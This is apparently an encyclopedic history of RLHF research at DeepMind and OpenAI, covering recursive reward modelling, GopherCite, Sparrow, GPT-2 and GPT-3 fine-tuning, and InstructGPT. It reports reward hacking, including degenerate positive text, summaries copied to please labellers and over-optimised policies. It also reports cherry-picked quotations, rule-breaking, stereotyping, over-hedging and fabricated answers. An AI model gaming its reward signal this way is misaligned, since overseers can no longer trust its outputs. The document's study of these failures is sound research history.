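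The last obstacle was the "reward-result gap", meaning that an agent can behave badly even with a correct reward function, for example because it has explored too little or its training has stalled.

Leike and colleagues proposed ten lines of research on these problems and compared their approach with alternatives such as debate and imitation. The research was meant to test whether reward modelling could scale, and they stressed that it was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

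### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling is a form of Christiano's iterated amplification that trains each agent by reward modelling. The first agent, A₁, learns from a person's unaided judgements. It then helps the person judge the work of A₂, which helps them judge the work of A₃, and so on.

Leike and colleagues gave the example of a user training an agent to write fantasy novels. She would have to read an entire book for each judgement, which is too slow for training. She therefore first trains assistants to summarise a plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these narrower tasks, so she can judge the assistants' work and train them by ordinary reward modelling.

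The novelist agent then produces a book, and the assistants report on it. The user combines their reports into an overall judgement, and a reward model learns to predict such judgements. The novelist trains on the predictions, writes more books, and receives more feedback. The user never has to write a novel or read every draft in full.

Together, the assistants have to check everything that matters. If none of them checked whether a book copied an existing one, for instance, the novelist might learn to plagiarise. Leike and colleagues hoped that agents could help with this too. One would propose how to divide up the evaluation, and another would point out what the first had missed.

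The researchers left open whether errors would accumulate, as they can in any form of amplification. For example, a plot summariser that overlooks contradictions would lead the user to reward contradictory plots. They suggested using several agents together, or training agents to look for mistakes, so that errors would shrink from one round to the next. If they could bound the errors, they could argue that every agent in the series was aligned, using reasoning similar to mathematical induction.

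In another version of amplification, a system imitates an expert's reasoning step by step, whereas in recursive reward modeling the user needs to evaluate only the outcome. Leike and colleagues expected that imitating the reasoning would make a system easier to interpret and trust, but possibly less competitive economically.

This work was one part of DeepMind's safety research. Leike's agent alignment team belonged to the technical AGI safety group, which also had a team studying agents' incentives and another analysing how trained agents made decisions. Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP, he said he did not expect RLHF to scale by itself, because it relies on people understanding in detail what a system is doing. He still counted recursive reward modelling among the ways to extend it.

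### GopherCite

By 2022, DeepMind was applying the method to language models, neural networks that write by predicting one piece of text after another. Such models can state falsehoods fluently, and a rater who doesn't know the answer has to research it or guess. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to give raters evidence for its answers. Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, was one of the project's two supervisors.

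GopherCite is based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It passes a question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer with a supporting quotation. A constraint on its output ensures the quotation matches the page word for word.

The researchers trained GopherCite in a repeated cycle. They first showed Gopher a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers. Contractors picked out the good ones, which gave about 5,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Raters then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a smaller language model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict the raters' choices. Finally, they used those predictions as the reward for training GopherCite with RL, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The RL algorithm was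 A2C, which Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari.

The raters said whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true, and which answer they preferred. Menick and colleagues took training data only from "super raters", contractors whose preferences had matched the researchers' on at least 85 per cent of a test set. This made the data more consistent, but it also selected people who shared the researchers' standards.

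The main tests used 115 factual questions from Google searches and 121 requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. GopherCite either gave its first answer or generated up to 64 and gave the one its reward model scored highest. The table shows how often raters found the answer both plausible and supported.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, first answer | 50% | 61% |
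| Factual questions, best of 64 | 80% | 75% |
| Explanations, first answer | 36% | 46% |
| Explanations, best of 64 (16 with RL) | 58% | 67% |

RL improved the first answer on both sets, but the best result on factual questions came without it. Menick and colleagues suspected that RL had made the answers less varied, so there was less to gain from choosing among many. The gap between 80 and 75 per cent could also be due to chance, since the margins of error were 6 to 8 points. The reward model was useful either way, and GopherCite also used it to determine when to say "I don't know". When the system declined about 30 per cent of the questions, its results on the rest rose to about 90 per cent for factual questions and 80 per cent for explanations.

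A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59 per cent of answers from one version of GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22 per cent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A correct answer would have been hard to support, because people rarely write that the drink does not give you wings.

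GopherCite's quotations help a rater judge its answers, roughly as assistants would in recursive reward modelling, but GopherCite chooses the quotations itself. It can quote one favourable study and omit several that failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues suggested that an opposing agent, as in debate, might find the missing evidence.

### Sparrow

Sparrow extended the use of evidence from single questions to conversation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They called their method "reinforcement learning from human feedback", whereas the GopherCite paper had used the term "human preferences" six months earlier.

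DeepMind's researchers wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, but raters may understand "harmless" differently. They therefore wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". Other rules barred Sparrow from claiming to have feelings or a human identity. The researchers drew on published studies of harmful language and consulted an in-house lawyer about legal, financial and medical advice.

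In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation, chose the best of several replies, and judged whether the evidence supported each factual reply. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers used these answers to train one reward model for preferences and another that estimated the chance that Sparrow had broken a given rule. They then trained Sparrow with RL on the sum of the two models' scores, plus small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. In part of this training, Sparrow played both user and assistant.

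The separate rules made judgements more consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement between raters was 0.53 when they were asked about specific rules and 0.37 when they were asked whether a conversation was harmful in general. Raters with a specific rule were also better at making the model break it. But when raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of their conversations revealed problems that none of the specific harm rules covered.

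When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 70 per cent for Chinchilla guided only by a written prompt. Raters who were trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Both Sparrow figures are for a version that generated eight replies and sent the one its reward models scored highest.

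Training Sparrow with only the preference reward model made raters like its replies much more but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule reward model reduced the rule-breaking, but Sparrow showed no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, and medical and legal advice. To protect raters' well-being, the researchers had collected less data on these rules. Sparrow could also find convincing web pages to support a medical answer it should not have given.

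Rules for individual replies miss faults that appear only across many replies. Glaese and colleagues asked Sparrow questions about people that the accompanying text didn't answer, so it should have said it didn't know. RL made it less likely to say so and more likely to choose a stereotype. On a scale from 0 for no bias to 1 for always choosing the stereotype, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, a change no rater could have noticed from one conversation.

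Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", and that it was not hard to find questions Sparrow answered incorrectly. These were good reasons not to release Sparrow to the public in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But they apply to one research system and do not explain DeepMind's wider decisions about products.

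## OpenAI's move from games to language models, 2017 to 2021

OpenAI began trying human feedback on language models five years before DeepMind published Sparrow. In mid-2017, around the time of the joint paper, Christiano built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, later the first author of OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2. They used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of neural network that reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano, who gives this account, doesn't explain why. The reason may have been that LSTMs wrote much less fluently than the models OpenAI had two years later, since a model learns little from a person's choice between two muddled texts.

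Irving, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. He was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important domain. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Christiano had hoped to finish a first version in the first half of that year, but he later said this schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The team had to build its own software for training large models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, and it completed its first project in 2019.

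### Why language

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the results of that project and explained the reasons for it. Until then, researchers had mostly tested reward learning in simple simulated worlds. People will probably need words to give an AI system a complicated goal in the real world, because words can express ideas about values. Honesty and tact, for example, matter in ordinary conversation but have no place in an Atari game.

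Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling also required language, because an AI system can hardly help a person judge something without explaining it. Before trying any of these methods, a team had to show that a language model could learn from human judgements.

Language models also had a fault that human feedback might correct. Developers usually adapted a model to a task by training it to reproduce texts that people had written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it teaches the model to imitate bad examples as well as good ones. Other researchers had tried RL with an automatic score called ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. But a summary can share many words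 with a good one and still be false. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their own best models, the one people preferred had the higher ROUGE score only about half the time, no better than chance.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this work mattered for capability as well as safety. They expected human feedback to make models easier to direct and also more useful, because it would fix mistakes that imitation leaves in place.

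### From clips to whole texts

In 2017 the reward model scored every step of a game or a robot's movement. A language model's step is to add one token (a word or part of a word), and a single token of a summary is rarely good or bad by itself. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used the reward model to give the whole text one score, and the RL algorithm had to estimate how much each token contributed to it. The algorithm they used was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman and others at OpenAI had published in 2017. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy.

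Labellers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so they had to read the original article or story only once for every four candidates. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to this case. If the four texts have rewards r₁ to r₄, the predicted probability that the labeller picks the first is:

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

For example, if the first text has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the labeller should pick it about 48 per cent of the time.

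The policy's starting point changed even more, from the Atari agents of 2017, which began by pressing buttons at random, to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters that had already learned to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages. It could already write grammatical English, so people only had to steer that ability. The reward model also began as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that produced a number. The team tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but the policy trained on two million texts, while the reward model had at most 60,000 human choices to learn from. To keep up with the policy, the reward model had to train on the same choices many times, which made it overfit.

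### The KL penalty

If RL rewards only a high score, a policy that starts as a good language model will move towards whatever text scores highest, whether or not that text is still language. Ziegler and colleagues showed this in a test where a program scored how positive a text sounded. The policy learned to write strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

To prevent this, they charged the policy for moving away from the original model. Let x be the text the model has to respond to and y its response. The original model would write y with probability ρ(y|x), and the policy in training writes it with probability π(y|x). If r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the charge, the policy trains on this reward:

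$$R = r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

If β is 0.1 and training has made a summary 20 times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.9. If training has instead made the summary half as likely, the logarithm is −0.69 and the score rises by 0.07. The researchers had scaled the rewards so that scores for the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1, which makes a penalty of 0.30 noticeable but small.

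The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is never negative, so on average any change to the policy incurs a penalty.

The best policy under this reward has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r/\beta}$$

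The best policy takes the original model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring texts. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write either of two summaries. If one scores 0.30 higher, the best policy writes it 20 times as often, because at that ratio the extra penalty equals the extra reward. Gibberish was very unlikely under the original model, so it stays rare unless its score is extremely high. A lower β gives the reward more weight.

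The penalty kept the policy's writing varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had been trained on. In some experiments, people judged only the style of a text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The idea for the penalty came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had worked on models that generate music and dialogue. Training runs with the same β could end up at different distances from the original model, so for some experiments the program adjusted β by up to 2 per cent at a time to keep the divergence near a target.

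### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

The first two tasks were about style. The model continued a short book excerpt by 24 tokens, and labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. Before involving people, the researchers tested the method with a program in place of the labellers. The program had learned to recognise positive product reviews, and it always chose the continuation it scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a small version of GPT-2 did nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores.

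People needed to give much less feedback than that. After 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 88 per cent of cases for positive style and 86 per cent for descriptive style. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. In one excerpt, characters walk up to a constable at a police station, and all three of the fine-tuned model's published continuations have him smiling at them. Labellers also preferred the fine-tuned model 77 per cent of the time to one trained on the review program's scores, so direct human judgement of "positive" worked better than an automatic substitute. But Ziegler and colleagues warned that the people who graded the models came from the same workforce that had trained them. High grades showed that the model had learned what these labellers liked, which may not have been what the researchers wanted.

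The second pair of tasks confirmed this warning. The model had to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the website Reddit, which often end with a summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. But the model had copied 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries from the post, and 98 per cent of those in its news summaries from the article. Labellers still slightly preferred a program that only copied the first three sentences.

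The table compares how much the summaries copied with how accurate they were. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, using 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles. The last two columns show how often a summary opened with the same three words as the original post or article.

| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Same opening, Reddit | Same opening, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1.3% | 10.4% |
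| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 7.9% | 16.6% |
| RL only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 28.3% | 77.6% |

Copying made it easy to be accurate. The models that paraphrased did it badly, swapping names or combining sentences in ways that made them false. The instructions told labellers to mark down inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so labellers who followed them would favour a model that copied. The model also showed some skill in choosing what to copy, nearly always skipping openings such as "hi" or "hello".

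That doesn't explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking whether sentences appeared in the original as a shortcut, since this is quick to do and a copied sentence is probably true. The reward model then learned to give copied sentences high scores. As with the simulated robot hand in 2017, human judges approved of the model's behaviour even though it wasn't quite what the researchers intended, but this time the judges could have seen the problem if they had been looking for it.

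### The sign error

During the work on style, a reorganisation of the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the texts people liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English. Because labellers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

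"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, just as any Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The labellers had been receiving these texts all along but could not stop the run. The accident also shows that the KL penalty keeps the text fluent but does not ensure that the model is trained towards the right goal. A model that writes fluently in pursuit of a bad goal can do more harm than one that produces noise.

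### Training the labellers

In the 2019 project, Scale AI recruited the labellers and checked their work. OpenAI sent Scale written instructions and about 100 examples. Scale had a few trusted workers answer a large set of questions, kept the questions on which they agreed, and mixed these in with the real questions to find freelancers who did poorly. But OpenAI collected feedback continuously while the model trained, as in 2017, and needed answers quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model had sometimes already learned from that person's choices.

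The task was also hard to do consistently. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Labellers agreed with the researchers less often, between 38 and 46 per cent of the time across two conflicting sets of figures in the paper. Sensible people can disagree about whether a summary that leaves something out is worse than one that repeats itself. The team had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model improved.

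For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labellers and when they collected comparisons. They collected comparisons in large batches, which gave them time to check the labellers' answers. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and kept it fixed while the policy trained. This was a compromise, because Christiano and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that feedback should continue alongside RL. The policy could exploit mistakes in the reward model until the next batch arrived, which made the KL penalty more important.

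OpenAI's researchers hired labellers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison so that no one earned more by rushing. New labellers went through paid training in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep labellers who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read it would overlook. Labellers then marked which summary they preferred, and how confidently, on a nine-point scale.

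Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and discuss disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The team dismissed the lowest performers. It also repeated one type of comparison in most batches to check whether the labellers' standards were shifting, and found little change.

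When comparing pairs of summaries from one of the models, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Taking the majority view of three labellers would have made the data more reliable, but the team usually spent the money on three different comparisons instead. Discarding answers that were low-confidence or came from less reliable labellers did not improve the reward model.

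High agreement means that the labellers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and defined the task as producing summaries that they themselves judged to be good. They thought this was reasonable for summaries but probably inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they recommended hiring labellers from the groups a system would affect. Among the 21 labellers who answered their optional survey, 45 per cent were American, 30 per cent were Filipino, and most had a university degree.

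### Small models against larger ones

Stiennon and colleagues again trained models to summarize Reddit posts, but dropped news articles because copying an article's first three sentences was too hard to beat. They kept 123,169 posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships. The models had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

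Each model first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate summaries people had written of their own posts. Reward modelling and RL then followed much as in 2019, except that labellers compared two summaries at a time, making 64,832 comparisons, and the KL term penalised moving away from the supervised model. Starting with supervised fine-tuning discouraged the copying seen in 2019. Summaries from the larger model trained with human feedback overlapped with the original posts slightly less than those from the supervised model of the same size.

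Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large, and around 70 per cent for the larger feedback model. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, 45 per cent of the larger feedback model's summaries received the top score, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent for the human-written summaries.

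Part of this advantage came from length, because the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. After a statistical correction for length, the larger model's summaries still beat the Reddit authors' own about 65 per cent of the time, but length explained roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model. The Reddit summaries were also a low standard, since many authors had written them hastily as an afterthought.

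The comparison with larger models is also limited because the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful human work, while the supervised models had only existing summaries from Reddit. If the labellers had spent the same hours writing excellent summaries, supervised fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap. The team considered this test too expensive. Running RL on the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor working for 320 days.

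The strongest sign that the models had learned something general came from their summaries of news articles. The larger model trained with human feedback had no training on news, but labellers rated its summaries almost as highly as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter.

### Pushing the reward model too hard

The reward model had learned a good deal about content. When someone reversed the roles of the people in a summary, for example so that the wrong partner had ended a relationship, the larger reward model gave the higher score to the correct version about 97 per cent of the time. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model gave the higher score to the shorter version less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred that version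 about three quarters of the time.

Some of the reward model's errors came from the kind of posts it was trained on. The researchers took summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, probably because many of the training posts asked for advice. The larger one usually scored the original higher, but it often scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone.

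A policy that trains long enough may find and exploit such errors. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on an earlier version of the smaller reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the results with the original posters' summaries. At first, moving away from the supervised model improved the summaries. As the policies moved further, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The two final models stopped at 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, whereas one over-optimised policy had moved 250 nats.

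This was the same reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues had seen in Atari games, but researchers could now plot it as a curve. Optimising for ROUGE had the same problem, and quality peaked earlier and at a lower level. The learned reward was therefore a better target than ROUGE, but only up to a point. Researchers needed new human judgements to find that point, because the reward model's own scores didn't show it. OpenAI's researchers later looked for mathematical laws that would predict it.

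### Summaries of whole books

Anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post in a minute or two, but the team's next project took on a task where judging was slow. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise entire books, mostly novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. Labellers needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write a summary. In the time they took to produce the project's roughly 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books this way.

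Instead, a fixed program divided each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, and the program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarise. They repeated this process until they had a summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds. The same model wrote the summaries at every level. Since a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, the model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.

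Labellers wrote some example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained the model in the same steps as for Reddit. At the higher levels, labellers read only the summaries from the level below, not the book. This is a simple case of recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries count as help from an AI assistant. Reading only the summaries made each judgement more than 50 times as fast as reading the book, but a labeller who received a false summary had no way to notice the error.

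For example, in a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not, so the model summarized the request as a marriage proposal. Other information may never reach the final summary. A detail in a mystery may matter only once the reader knows the ending, and resentment may build slowly through moments too small to include in any one summary.

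For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. This tested whether good judgements of the parts had led to good summaries of whole books, which they had done only occasionally. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 per cent. On average its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and many read like lists of events. The model's summaries of whole books also scored well below its summaries of individual parts, because errors from every level had accumulated.

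Training on every level of the process worked no better than training only on the opening section of each book, and the last of the largest models did worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. Christiano later wrote that he had expected this kind of work to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was off by a factor of about 100.

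The project did supply the test against supervised fine-tuning that the Reddit work lacked, with the same labellers producing both the examples and the comparisons. For summaries of single passages, a model with 6 billion parameters did about as well with 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons as with 10,000 examples. At twice those amounts, the model trained on both did clearly better than the one trained on examples alone. Making a comparison also took less than a third as long as writing an example. Comparisons were therefore a better use of human time, but only after the model had been trained on enough good examples to write reasonably well.

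The labelling followed the methods of the Reddit project, with many of the same people. A second labeller often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could reply. Labellers agreed less when they worked from incoherent summaries, which suggests that poor help from a weak model also makes human feedback less reliable. Leike and colleagues had worried in 2018 that errors might build up in this way.

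### Changes of staff

When the book project was published in September 2021, most of the people who had started this work had already left OpenAI. Irving went to DeepMind after the 2019 project, and Christiano took over his team. Some of its members then started using the method in OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this group, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. The other members worked on tasks where people need help from AI, beginning with the book project.

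Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike arrived from DeepMind to lead OpenAI's alignment team. Wu and colleagues name both as managers of the team. Amodei had left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic, a rival AI company focused on safety, with a group of former colleagues that included Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. The 2017 paper had three authors from OpenAI, Christiano, Amodei and Brown, and all of them had now left. Leike had been one of its three authors from DeepMind.

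## InstructGPT and ChatGPT

By early 2021, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to a model and get text back. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the web, but customers mostly wanted it to do what they asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* illustrated the difference with the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests like it, starting with one about the theory of gravity.

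This was a reasonable continuation, since a web page that contains one such request may well be a list of them. Schulman told TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that nothing makes an untuned model answer a question as well as it can, rather than with a joke or a riddle. Customers could often get what they wanted by putting a few worked examples before their request (few-shot prompting), but Schulman called this an art that was tricky to get right.

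OpenAI's solution was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with RLHF to follow instructions. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. They called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

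On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default on its API and that it was applying its alignment research to its product for the first time. According to a footnote in the announcement, the deployed models were trained on the same human feedback as those in the paper, but with a "slightly different training method". The paper's results are therefore good evidence about the method, but they show only approximately how the deployed models performed.

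### One request through three stages

OpenAI needed instructions to train a model on, but people rarely sent them to GPT-3 because it followed them so badly. Labellers therefore wrote the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on the uses that companies had described when applying for access to the API. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on labellers' answers alone and released it as a beta in January 2021. Customers tried it on the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Their requests became most of the data for the later stages. The researchers removed personal details, took at most about 200 requests from any one customer, and used some customers' requests only for testing.

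The moon-landing request can show what happened at each stage, although the particular answers and scores below are invented.

In the first stage, a labeller writes a good answer to a prompt, perhaps a few short sentences about people who flew to the moon in a rocket, walked around and came home. GPT-3 then learns to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained it on about 13,000 prompts, going through them 16 times. After the first pass, the model became worse at predicting answers it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop training, but labellers preferred models trained for longer.

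In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes four to nine answers to the request, and a labeller ranks them. Suppose it writes four. One explains the landing simply, one gives facts about the moon's orbit that a child wouldn't follow, and two repeat the request in other words. The labeller ranks them in that order, with the last two tied. Four answers make six pairs, and the program drops the tied pair, leaving five comparisons from one reading of the request. Nine answers give up to 36. This stage used about 33,000 prompts and produced roughly ten times as many comparisons.

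The reward model gives each answer a score r and trains on all the pairs from one prompt together. If there are N pairs, and r_w and r_l are the scores of the better and worse answer in a pair, the loss is:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, averaged over the pairs in the ranking. If the simple explanation scores 1, the facts about the orbit 0 and the two repetitions −1 each, the loss is about 0.24. If all four answers scored the same, it would be 0.69. Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling the pairs from all the rankings into one large set, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appears in several pairs. Keeping the pairs from each ranking together prevented this and was faster, since the model had to score each answer only once.

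The third stage is RL with PPO. The model receives a request, writes one answer and gets one score, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. If it repeats the moon-landing request, it scores badly, and that kind of answer becomes rarer. InstructGPT's published answer to that request begins "People went to the moon". The researchers shifted the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero, so a positive score meant that the reward model rated an answer above the labellers' average. They used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and the model wrote about 256,000 answers, or roughly eight per prompt.

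The models came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained all three using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, about one-thirtieth the size of the largest model, because larger reward models were sometimes unstable to train and required much more computing power.

### What labellers preferred

The researchers compared the models on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT to that of the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

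GPT-3 was at a disadvantage in this test because customers had written the requests for a model that follows instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and got much the same result. They also gave GPT-3 a prefix of examples to help it follow instructions. To find a good prefix, Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida held a competition, which Almeida won, after each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3. GPT-3 did better with the prefix, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time.

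Other groups had already fine-tuned language models on instructions by rewriting academic datasets as requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent. The academic collections leaned towards tasks whose answers a program can check, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Most of the product's uses had no formula for a good answer, which was the situation Christiano and colleagues had in mind in 2017.

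InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English, but the model could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog and explain what a list in a computer program was for. Ouyang and colleagues found this encouraging for alignment, because people can't supervise a model on every task. But they chose these examples by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded. The model also often replied in English to requests in other languages.

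InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain things, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

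### Truthfulness, toxicity and harmful requests

On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

InstructGPT improved more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when the judges were automatic than when they were human. Automatic judges rated 25 per cent of the largest GPT-3's answers both true and informative, and 69 per cent of InstructGPT's. Human judges found an improvement that Ouyang and colleagues called "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The preprint says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, whereas the conference version says only "more often". In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank two of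 TruthfulQA's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, for pointing out that the automatic measure exaggerated the gains.

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equal. When the researchers asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic, scoring 0.40 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

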